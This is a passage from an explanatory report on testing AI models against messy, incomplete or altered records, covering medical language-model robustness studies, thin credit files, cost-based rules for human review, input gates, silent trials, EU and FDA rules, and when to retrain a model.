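| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

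Joshi replaced at most 30% of words with homophones but removed up to 50% of words, so the comparison favors homophones. Typing errors also went up to 50%, but they never made performance collapse.

A misspelt word keeps most of its letters, and the words around it narrow down what it can be. Only one English word fits "dicsharge", for example. Redaction leaves only the surrounding words. One of Joshi's questions asks how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) and quality of life, and the redacted version removes "icterus" and "life". Any reader can restore "life" after "quality of", but several conditions affect the whites of the eyes, and the reader can't tell which one the user meant.

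Some spelling mistakes also destroy information. If dictation software writes "ilium" (a hip bone) for "ileum" (part of the small intestine), the result is a real word that may fit the sentence. A wrong digit in a dose is even worse, because the neighbouring digits give no clue to the right one.

A model can score higher on altered text without classifying it better. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease", and the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is also reasonable. When Joshi garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label and gained a point because the most important word was no longer readable.

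False information reduces models' accuracy more than unfamiliar wording does. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that misleading statements lowered the accuracy of small open models by 6.8 percentage points on average, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano by 8 points. Replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered the open models' accuracy by 1.8 points and did not lower GPT-4.1 Nano's.

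### Stable averages and changed advice

Hospital notes can also lose a good deal of content without much effect on the average score. Koo (2025), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, asked two models to predict which of 46 groups of diagnoses would appear at a patient's next hospital visit. The data were discharge summaries from up to five visits for each of 8,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. Koo damaged the notes in four ways, one at a time:

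- removing 20–30% of laboratory values
- copying in text from an earlier note, at a rate of 30–40%
- replacing 5–15% of the text with homophones
- swapping 5–15% of characters for similar ones, as scanning software does when it reads "history" as "h1story"

The top ten predictions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included 47.9% of the later diagnoses with the original notes, and between 47.8% and 48.1% with the damaged ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the figure was 36.3% with the original notes and between 36.1% and 36.4% with the damaged ones. The notes probably contain enough repetition to make up for the damage. If a patient has chronic kidney disease, every summary is likely to mention it, so the model can do without some of the creatinine values.

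An unchanged average can still hide many changed answers. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways that left the medical facts alone. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, for advice, and checked whether it was to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. They counted only the changes beyond the normal variation between repeated runs. These are the results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points:

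| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamations and words like "really" | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy did not change, but accuracy does not measure how much harm each error does. Suppose a model advises 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If a change in the text's style makes it wrongly send four sick patients home, but also stops it from sending four healthy ones to a clinic, it is still right about 80, even though the four sick patients are much worse off.

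In a separate test on about 1,300 written cases, the same team did find that the models' diagnostic accuracy fell, by about 7 percentage points after each of seven changes to the text. The drop was similar for typing errors, capital letters and a swap of the patient's gender, which is odd because these changes should not make a text equally hard to read. Part of the drop may come from something that all the altered runs had in common.

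Doctors also react to how a patient writes, so the models need a human comparison. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 texts to four models and 36 medical students. They conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more, while summaries and simulated conversations affected the students more. The evidence on style is weaker than it looks, because their measure, mutual information, can be low even when answers are stable. It measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero even though none of its answers changed. The models almost never recommended that patients manage at home, which would lower their scores however stable their advice was.

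### The same numbers in a different layout

Clinical measurements offer less repetition than a discharge summary, because each reading usually appears once. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, took the vital signs of 200 patients and wrote them out in three layouts: a structured list, a fixed sentence and the varied style of real clinical notes. The resulting test, ClinicNumRobBench, has 1,624 questions with answers that a program calculated. The 17 models did about as well with the fixed sentence as with the list in most cases, but most did worse with the notes. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

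| Task | GPT-5: list | GPT-5: notes | GPT-4.1 mini: list | GPT-4.1 mini: notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one reading | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Calculate from readings | 97.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| Find when a reading was highest, lowest or past a limit | 86.7% | 72.2% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Count readings that meet a condition | 78.6% | 62.2% | 82.6% | 71.6% |

The layout matters most when the model has to go through the whole series, where one misread value can change the answer. A test that asked only for single readings would show little effect from the layout.

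To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues altered the fixed sentence one feature at a time and repeated the counting questions. Changing the punctuation between readings made almost no difference. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, especially in combination, as in "BP 120/70" for "blood pressure 120/70 mmHg". This fits the explanation for misspelt words, since the full name and the unit both help identify the number, and a reader usually needs only one.

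Some of the drop may come from faults in the test. When the researchers checked 100 of the rewritten outputs, 96 were correct. If that 4% error rate applies to each set of readings, a question that covers ten sets has about a one-in-three chance of including a faulty one, though many such faults would not affect the answer. The notes were also about twice as long as the list. The experiment with the fixed sentence avoids most of these problems, so the effect of abbreviations and units is better supported.

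### Bangla news with transcription and typing errors

Different types of model can react differently to the same errors. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested event detection in Bangla, in which a model must find the word that signals an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assign it to one of 40 types. It compared encoder models, which label each word of a sentence, with generative models, which write out their answer. All the models in the table below were trained on clean newspaper text. The scores are F1 averaged over the event types, out of 100.

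| Model | Type | Clean news | Automatic TV transcripts | Typing errors | Average of the two noisy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | Encoder | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| BanglaBERT Large | Encoder | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Generative | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 54.9 |

The encoder models lost 11 to 15 points on average and the generative ones 3 to 4. Sijan and colleagues describe the generative models as markedly more robust, which is true of the losses. But XLM-R Large still had the highest average score on noisy text, so a newsroom choosing among these four would do best with the model that lost the second most. (Training on noisy text also narrowed the gap.)

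The test with typing errors is easier to compare with the clean test, because the researchers added the errors to the same sentences. The television transcripts contain different sentences, so a lower score on them may partly reflect harder material.

How the models compared also depended on which words were misspelt. With 40% of words misspelt, the larger generative models did better than the encoders when the event word was affected. When only the surrounding words were affected, most differences between models were not statistically significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models.

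Joshi's results instead favor encoders. The performance of BlueBERT, an encoder, never fell by more than half, while the GPT model accounted for 12 of the 15 collapses. Neither type is therefore safer in general.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the necessary information remains in the text. Koo's models could draw on several summaries of the same patient, whereas a vital sign or an event word may appear only once. The choice of measure also contributes, because Koo reported average scores, in which gains and losses cancel out, while Gourabathina and colleagues counted each change of advice.

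Severity differs just as widely. Joshi cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typing error, so most contain none. Yet even the mildest setting in the experiment damaged around a tenth of the text.

In the Bangla study, larger generative models lost less performance than smaller ones from the same family. Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well cope better with spelling errors, but no model can recover a fact that the text doesn't contain.

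### Patients whose care is spread over several systems

Such gaps are spread unevenly across the population. An American hospital's database usually covers only care from its own network, so its records are incomplete for patients who also go elsewhere. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by linking the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks to insurance claims, which cover care from any provider. The patients were 65 or older and had a history of cardiovascular problems or medication.

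An algorithm estimated how complete each patient's record was, mainly from signs of regular primary care within the network. The researchers compared the top 20% with everyone else. They trained models on 180,950 patients from one network and tested them on 103,061 from the other, with separate models for the two groups. These are the test results for heart attacks and strokes within a year:

| | More complete records | Less complete records |
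|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event, according to the hospital record | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Patients with an event, with insurance claims added | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| AUROC, scored against the hospital record | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| AUROC, scored with insurance claims added | 0.802 | 0.659 |

Patients with less complete records had more heart attacks and strokes, but the hospital record contained only 28% of these events, so these patients seem healthier going by that record alone. A missing diagnosis code looks the same as good health, both to a model and to the people who test it.

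The performance gap between the groups also looks much smaller when measured with only the hospital's own data. The difference in AUROC is 0.085 when scored against the hospital record and 0.143 when claims are added. This is probably because patients who get most of their care elsewhere have few recorded illnesses and events, so a model that gives them a low risk appears to be right. A hospital cannot find this error by testing on more of its own records. It needs claims or another outside source for at least a sample of patients.

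Each group had its own model, so the gap reflects both poorer training data and poorer records at the time of prediction. The patients may also differ, since some people with incomplete records have no regular doctor and others may have come to a large hospital for a single specialist treatment. The gap remained for deaths, which the hospital record captured much better (80.5% and 88.5%), with an AUROC of 0.743 for one group and 0.849 for the other.

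### Thin credit files

Lenders have a similar problem with people who have borrowed little. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit reports on 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 to test how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

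The score's AUROC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also made the score less accurate.

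To test whether a better model would narrow the gap, Blattner and Nelson built their own from up to 219 variables. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, had almost no effect on the gap. Differences in what the files contained, such as few accounts or past defaults, explained between 46% and 53% of the gap.

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of their missed payments never reach the credit bureaus, or that their incomes are less stable, so a first default is harder to foresee. Adding data on payday loans did not help. The group labels are also imperfect, because the researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses and used a credit bureau's estimate of income.

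A short credit history can stay short, because a person who is refused a loan cannot build a record of repaying one. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half.

### Equal on complete records, unequal in use

A model can treat every kind of record the same way for everyone and still serve one group worse. Suppose it is right on 90% of complete records and 60% of incomplete ones, whoever the patient is. In group A, 10% of records are incomplete, and in group B, 40% are:

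group A: (0.90 × 90) + (0.10 × 60) = 87%

group B: (0.60 × 90) + (0.40 × 60) = 78%

A test on complete records would show 90% accuracy for both groups. Reporting results by group would reveal the nine-point gap but not its cause. The table compares this hospital with another where the same totals have a different cause. Accuracy on complete records is 90% for both groups at both hospitals.

| | Incomplete records: A | Incomplete records: B | Accuracy on them: A | Accuracy on them: B | Overall: A | Overall: B |
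|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 87% | 78% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 20% | 75% | 30% | 87% | 78% |

At Hospital 1, group B has more incomplete records. At Hospital 2, both groups have the same share of incomplete records, but the model does far worse on group B's incomplete records, perhaps because they are missing different facts. Reporting accuracy only by completeness would not reveal this gap either. If the groups are equally large, Hospital 2's accuracy on incomplete records is 52.5%, which matches neither group's accuracy. Testers therefore need to report results for each combination of group and kind of mess.

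Credit files partly resemble Hospital 1, because sparse files are more common in some groups. The altered patient messages are closer to Hospital 2, because men's and women's messages received the same changes. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Across most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise against seeing a clinician when the patient was a woman.

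Breaking results down this far leaves few records in each group unless testers oversample the rare combinations, and Koo's results by ethnic group show how easily small numbers can mislead. Koo concludes that damaged notes make predictions less stable for minorities, and that group size doesn't explain this. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash with undamaged notes, the confidence interval for the share of diagnoses found was already 11.1% of the estimate for 221 patients of unknown race, compared with 2.1% for 5,742 white patients. The difference in group size alone would make the interval for patients of unknown race about 10.4%. With damaged notes, that interval was between 10.8% and 11.9%, so the damage hardly widened it. The damage changed the share of diagnoses found by no more than about 1.1 points in any ethnic group, and sometimes raised it.

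Koo found larger swings for rare diagnoses. Among patients aged 18 to 40, GPT-4o mini's score for blood and endocrine cancers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the text had scanning errors, while its score for another group of cancers rose from 0.13 to 0.18. Koo gives no margins of error, and a few patients could account for either change.

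## How should edge-case results decide whether a system is deployed?

An organisation can use edge-case results to decide whether to deploy a system by comparing, for each slice, the cost of the system's errors with the cost of having a person handle those records. To do this, it needs to know each slice's share of cases in use, the system's error rate on that slice, and how much an error and a human review each cost.

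### What an error costs and what a review costs

Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, in any currency. Complete records make up 70% of cases, and the system gets 3% of them wrong. The other 30% lack a key field, and the system gets 20% of those wrong. Assume for now that reviewers are always right.

| Policy | Complete records | Incomplete records | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0.70 × 3% × 100 = 2.1 | 0.30 × 20% × 100 = 6.0 | 8.1 |
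| Send incomplete records to people | 2.1 | 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Send everything to people | 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 | 2.4 | 8.0 |

Automating a slice is cheaper than reviewing it when:

error rate < cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

Here the limit is 8 ÷ 100 = 8%, so the system should handle the complete records and leave the incomplete ones to people. This is a simple form of Chow's reject rule, from early research on pattern recognition.

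The overall error rate is a poor guide to this decision. It is 8.1%, just above the limit, so a manager who saw only that figure would send every record to people. If 29% of records were incomplete instead of 30%, the rate would be 7.9%, and the same manager would automate everything. Either policy costs nearly twice as much as splitting the records between people and the system.

Chow's rule applies to single cases as well as to slices. Suppose the missing field hardly matters in two thirds of the incomplete records, where the system's error rate is 4%, but the error rate in the remaining third is 52%. The average for incomplete records is still 20%. If the software can distinguish the two groups, people need to review only the second, which is a tenth of all cases, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 3.7.

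Few organisations know exactly what an error costs, but a rough estimate may be enough to choose a policy. In this example, having people review only the incomplete records is cheapest if an error costs between 40 (8 ÷ 20%) and 267 (8 ÷ 3%). Below 40, it is cheapest to automate everything, and above 267, it is cheapest to review everything.

Using a single cost for every error can also hide a large difference between kinds of error. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out that a false sepsis alert takes up nursing time and leads to unnecessary antibiotics, while a missed case may lead to death. If all the errors on incomplete records were false alarms with a cost of 10 each, the average cost would be only 2 per record, and the hospital could automate its handling of those records despite the 20% error rate.

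The error rates are estimates from samples. If the 20% represents 10 errors in 50 incomplete records, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 33%. The whole interval is above the 8% limit, so even this small sample is enough to show that the error rate on incomplete records is too high. If the 3% represents 3 errors in 100 complete records, the interval is about 1% to 8.5%, which extends past the limit, so the testers need a larger sample of complete records before they can be confident about automating them.

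### When reviewers make mistakes too

Reviewers often see the same incomplete record as the system. If they can't find the missing fact, they may be guessing as well. Their mistakes add to the cost of a review:

full cost of a review = 8 + (reviewers' error rate × 100)

| Reviewers' error rate on incomplete records | Full cost of a review | Cost per case if people review incomplete records |
|---|---|---|
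| 0% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 13 | 6.0 |
| 12% | 20 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 28 | 10.5 |

At a reviewer error rate of 12%, review costs as much as automation, and above that rate review is the worse option. Testers should therefore also measure the reviewers' accuracy on the same messy cases they use to test the system.

How much human review helps depends largely on whether reviewers can find the information the software lacks. Staff could often have found the cancer stage that CLL-TIM was missing, but completing a record by hand took nearly an hour, and a realistic estimate of the review workload has to include that time.

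Reviewers who see the system's answer first may also adopt its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias. Abdelqader and colleagues cite mammography experiments in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and inexperienced readers most of all. If reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors on incomplete records and add none of their own, errors remain in 8% of those records. This brings the total cost of review to 16 per record and reduces the saving compared with automation from 12 per record to 4.

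Review also takes staff. At 10,000 cases a month, the policy in the example produces 3,000 reviews. If the team can manage only 1,000, it should start with the records where review is expected to prevent the most harm. Before deploying the system, the organisation has to decide what happens to the other 2,000.

### Input gates and other limits on use

An organisation can deploy a system for some records but not others, for example by using an input gate, a check before or around the model that blocks or reroutes unsuitable records. The simplest gate requires a minimum set of fields. Others look for placeholders, impossible values or contradictions. In the taxi table, a gate could catch the fare of −1, the trip that ends before it starts and the average speed of 984 miles an hour. It could not catch a distance of 6.3 miles that should have been 5.3.

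A gate should check the fields that edge-case tests have shown to matter for the particular question, because counting blank fields is usually too crude. CLL-TIM's correct and incorrect predictions came from patients with similar amounts of missing data, and a stroke score can be certain with three facts missing but uncertain with only one missing.

A gate makes errors of its own. Suppose one stops 90% of the incomplete records in the example and mistakenly stops 5% of the complete ones:

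| Record | Share of all cases | Handled by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, passed | 66.5% | System | 2.0 |
| Complete, stopped | 3.5% | People | 0.3 |
| Incomplete, stopped | 27% | People | 2.2 |
| Incomplete, passed | 3% | System | 0.6 |

The total is about 5.0 per case, compared with 4.5 for a perfect gate, so this one is still well worth having.

If a check makes fields compulsory, staff may enter placeholders to get past it. An "unknown" option that sends the record to a person avoids this.

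An abstention threshold applies to the system's output instead of its input. With the costs above, the system should answer only when it is at least 92% likely to be right. CLL-TIM used a similar threshold and made confident predictions for about a quarter of patients in live use. The method relies on accurate confidence figures, which may become unreliable on messy records first. Testers should check separately how often the system is wrong on incomplete records when it reports at least 92% confidence.

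An organisation can also permit a narrower use. For example, Epic advises disregarding its newer sepsis scores in the first hour if there is no blood count. Busy staff can forget such advice, so it is safer for the software to withhold the score. Alternatively, the organisation can use the system on all records but limit which decisions depend on its output. An error does less harm if the output only affects the order in which staff read files than if it closes a case.

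Abdelqader and colleagues sort clinical uses by risk. They would allow chart summaries for a clinician's review under ordinary oversight, require local validation and human review for risk alerts, and avoid autonomous diagnosis without formal evidence and governance. Their scheme is based on the type of use, but the state of the records can also change the risk. A summary of a chart with half its pages missing may mislead a clinician who has no time to open the original.

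### What gates cost in coverage

Every record that a gate stops must be handled another way, and there can be many of them. For example, PREDICT v3 is a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to patients from MA.27, a trial of hormone treatments that enrolled women between 2003 and 2008. The tool gave no valid prediction for 23.8% to 25.8% of the patients because information was missing.

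A clinic might lose fewer patients to missing data than this study did. The trial data lacked several of the tool's inputs, including smoking status and Ki-67, a marker of how fast cancer cells divide. The researchers inferred what they could from the trial's rules and the standard care of the time. A doctor using the tool today could ask the patient whether she smokes.

Pilgram and colleagues also trained models that accept blanks, which gave predictions for the patients PREDICT could not score. One of them, a random survival forest, combines many decision trees. Its predicted risks differed from the observed risks by no more than 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for PREDICT.

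These results don't show that a hospital can safely remove the gate. The new models were trained on data from patients in the same trial, which gave them an advantage over PREDICT, and they did less well in another trial with different kinds of patients. A hospital would also need to know how accurate they are for the patients PREDICT turned away, since an average across all patients could hide poor results for that group.

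Eye screening in Thailand is an older example of the problems a gate can cause. The software used to detect diabetic eye disease needed clear photographs, and it rejected many of those taken in clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that conditions on site affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

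A test restricted to good photographs would miss patients who go unscreened after the software rejects their pictures. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, the software rejects 20 of the pictures, and half of those 20 patients never see a specialist. Ten people go unscreened, but the software's error rate would not include them.

The right gate therefore depends on what happens to the cases it stops. The worked example's figure of 8 per refusal applies when a reviewer is available. If a refusal instead means a long journey and a delayed diagnosis, the figure might be 25. That would be worse than the 20 per case for automating the incomplete records, so the system at that clinic should answer, even though its error rate is the same. Better still, the clinic could reduce refusals by improving the lighting or retaking the photograph while the patient is there.

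### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live records but nobody sees or acts on its output. The trial tests the live data feed, which an archived test set cannot do. CLL-TIM's developers discovered how many important fields were empty only when they connected the model to a live record system.

To run one, the team fixes the model, its thresholds and its gates in advance. The software stores the time, the output and each record exactly as it arrived, because staff may correct or complete the record afterwards. Later, the team adds the true outcomes and calculates error rates and coverage for each slice.

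The rarest important type of record determines how long the trial has to last. At 50 cases a day, a hospital where 30% of records are incomplete will collect 300 incomplete records in about 20 days. If 3% of records contain a contradiction, collecting 300 takes about 200 days. Checking predictions against outcomes can take even longer. If a model predicts infections over two years, a full check takes two years, although the team can see within days which fields are empty.

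Because nobody acts on the output, the system can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. In the evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model, by contrast, the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that counted towards a sepsis diagnosis.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output. Abdelqader and colleagues think that more clinical tools fail because of poor implementation, such as alerts that come too late or too often, than because of a weak model. Staff may also start recording different things once they know which fields the system uses. A silent trial should therefore be followed by a limited release, with people checking the output, before wider use.

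### Watching the blanks after release

Once a system is in use, tracking the share of missing values in each field is one of the quickest ways to detect that something has changed, because blanks can be counted the same day, while outcomes may take months to arrive.

If 10% of lactate results were missing during testing and the hospital now processes 400 records a week, chance alone would make the weekly missing rate vary with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard errors would sound below 5.5% or above 14.5%. With 50 fields, the hospital would make 2,600 such checks a year and could expect about seven false alarms, which is manageable.

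A fall in missing values deserves attention as well as a rise, since it may mean that doctors have begun testing different patients. Monitoring should also cover placeholder values, fields that go missing together, and the share of records that each gate stops. Separate counts for each site are useful because one clinic's broken connection may hardly affect the total.

Teams can also use these counts to tell when to revisit the original decision. If the share of incomplete records in the worked example rises from 30% to 50%, the cost per case rises from 4.5 to 5.5 and the number of reviews from 3,000 to 5,000 a month. The increase in reviews may be the more urgent problem.

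A model can get worse even when the number of missing values stays stable. In Groenwold's simulation, about half the values were missing both before and after the blanks became random, yet the change left the model with a missing-value indicator little better than guessing. An organisation therefore also has to check outcomes for a sample of cases in each important slice.

Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. They recommend tracking how often staff override the system, how quickly staff act, and what happens to patients, as well as the model's accuracy.

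### Can one bad slice block a release?

The argument for deploying a system with a good average error rate is that rejecting it can also harm people. Suppose staff make errors in 12% of all cases. A new system makes errors in 3% of complete records and 14% of incomplete ones, or 6.3% overall. Rejecting it because it is two points worse than staff on incomplete records would result in nearly twice as many total errors as deploying it.

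Blocking every release with a weak slice would also stop some good systems. If a sound system has an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 slices through bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Testers should therefore decide before the test which slices can block a release, and collect enough records for each.

The argument against relying on the average is that some people may gain while others lose. Patients whose care is spread over several hospitals tend to have incomplete records, and minority borrowers more often have thin credit files. In an average, better decisions for people with full records can offset worse ones for people with incomplete records, who may already be at a disadvantage. The calculation of total harm has the same weakness because it ignores who is harmed.

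An organisation can often avoid this choice by using the system only where it does better than staff. In the example, staff would keep handling the incomplete records. The overall error rate would be 5.7%, lower than with full automation, and nobody would be worse off. This works only if the software can identify the records it handles poorly as they arrive. It can easily detect an empty field, but perhaps not a doctor's note that contradicts a coded diagnosis.

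The average result is a reasonable basis for release if errors are easy to reverse and the same party gets the benefits and bears the losses, as when a company sorts its own invoices. Poor results on one group of records should block release if the errors are serious and hard to undo, they affect particular people, and no check can separate those records from the rest. The organisation can still release the system for another purpose where the same errors would do less harm.

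### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including many used in lending, recruitment and medicine. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their name, from deployers, which use it. These provisions bear most directly on messy records, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union:

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
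| 9 | Providers test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to check that it performs consistently for its purpose |
| 10 | Test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose |
| 13 | Instructions give the tested accuracy and known circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, specifications for the input data |
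| 26 | Deployers monitor the system and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative |

None of these four articles expressly requires testing on incomplete or contradictory records, though Article 9 comes closest in practice. A provider that knows 30% of live records will lack a key field could hardly show consistent performance by testing only complete ones. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and overall, so a good average would not excuse an unacceptable risk from one hazard.

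Under Article 10, data sets must be "free of errors and complete" "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose, according to the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. They must also take account of the setting in which the system will be used, and providers must identify relevant data gaps. A test record that faithfully reproduces a blank from live use, with a correct answer attached, arguably meets these requirements better than a tidied one. A provider might read "free of errors and complete" as an instruction to remove messy records from the test set, but the full wording doesn't support that reading well. The Commission's plain-language summary says "free of errors" without the qualification, though the Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

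These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an older system that nobody had tested in this way.

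The main US document on medical devices with AI, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It covers data management, validation and performance monitoring, but its recommendations are not binding, so it cannot require manufacturers to test on messy records. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made the final version a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. A separate FDA guidance on planned changes to a model is already final, and its current version dates from August 2025.

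The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper to seek views on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

Some clinical software falls outside device regulation. The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, exempt software supports a clinician's judgment and explains its inputs, data quality, validation and limitations clearly enough for the clinician to review the recommendation. Describing data quality is useful, but it doesn't test how the software performs when the data are poor. The day after the revision, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

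TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, includes checklist items on how researchers handled missing data and how users should deal with poor or unavailable inputs. A study can satisfy both items with a description, without testing the model on such inputs.

None of the rules compared here specifies a test on messy records, so a buyer who wants one should write it into the contract, including the subsets of records to test, the minimum number of records in each and the error rates that would block release. The comparison does not cover Article 15 of the AI Act, which deals with accuracy and robustness, or regulators' guidance on banks' models.

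## When should failures lead to retraining, and when to another repair?

Retraining is the right repair when the fact the system needed was in the record and reached the model, but the model used it wrongly. If the fact was missing or never reached the model, retraining leaves the cause in place. Developers should therefore find out what went wrong in each failed case before they change the model.

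### Finding the cause

A tester can usually find the cause with three checks:

1. Search the complete original record, including notes, attachments and other files. If a careful person can neither find the fact nor work it out, it is absent.
2. Look at the input that the software stored for the case. If the fact is in the record but not in that input, the model never received it. With an agent, also check whether it opened the right file or sheet.
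3. Put the fact into the input in plain form and run the case again, several times if the answers vary. If the answers are now right, the model had trouble reading the fact. If they are still wrong, it had trouble using it.

The same wrong answer can have several causes. Suppose a model reports that a patient has never had a stroke. Perhaps nobody asked her, the software cut off the page that mentions her stroke, or the model didn't recognise "CVA", a common abbreviation for a stroke. Only the last might call for retraining, and even then a list of abbreviations in the prompt may be enough.

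| Finding | Example | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in no available record | Nobody asked about an earlier stroke | Add the question to the intake form, have the system ask, or send the case to a person |
| The model never received the fact | A contract tool passed on only the first 10,000 characters | Pass on the whole document or connect the missing field |
| The fact arrived in a misleading form | A program counted a fare of −1 as a price | Convert the value before it reaches the model |
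| The model had the fact and misused it | An agent added up two conflicting quantities for one product | Change the instructions or tools, then consider retraining |

Developers can test a new prompt in an afternoon and undo it just as quickly, whereas a retrained model may behave differently on every record. But in ClinDet-Bench, a dramatic warning in the prompt made models abstain more often, even when the record had enough information to answer the question.

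Some repairs to the records can make retraining necessary, because a blank may mean something different once staff start filling in the field, as Danish hospitals did for CLL-TIM. After such a change, the team should recheck the model's calibration and retrain it if its probabilities are off.

### Why retraining can't restore a missing fact

Of 100 patients with the same record as Clara, the invented patient whose stroke history nobody knew, five might have had a stroke and therefore be at high risk. A model given only these identical records cannot distinguish those five from the other 95. If it labels all 100 low-risk, it makes five errors, and no amount of training can reduce that number. Varying the answers at random would add errors on average.

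Retraining could still teach the model that the chance of a stroke in this group is 5%, which is useful if the model predicts probabilities. It could also teach the model to infer the missing fact from other fields, if they reveal it. In Clara's case, the only way to get all 100 people right is to ask them.

Whether a language model learns to ask or abstain depends on the answers in its training examples. If developers train it on Clara's record with the answer "low risk" because they later learned that she never had a stroke, they teach it to say things the record doesn't support. The training answer should be "cannot be determined" or a question about earlier strokes.

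The examples also need to show when abstention is wrong. Developers can include the same record with the stroke history filled in, and records like Anna's, where several facts are missing but the answer is certain. Without these, the model may learn to abstain whenever a record has a blank.

### Cleaning programs that run before the model

When the facts are present but inconsistently formatted, a cleaning program can convert them. TabClean, the system by Wang and colleagues, has language models write such a program once. People first correct a sample of 110 to 369 rows, which takes one to two hours. The language models look for recurring faults in the sample and write Python code to repair them. TabClean runs each version on the sample and keeps the one with the best score. The finished program can clean the whole table, and later tables with the same columns, without calling a language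 model.

Each repair has a guard, a condition that a value must meet before the program changes it. In a table of 200,000 tax records, one rule turns a rate of 7.0 into 7 but leaves 1.95 alone. TabClean fills a blank only if another column or a group of related rows supplies the value unambiguously.

Given 150 corrected rows from the tax table, the system produced a program that made 118,150 correct repairs in the remaining rows and changed no correct cell. The language models cost eight cents. IterClean, which has a language model inspect the data directly, repaired almost nothing in the same table, and Wang and colleagues put its cost at $93.49.

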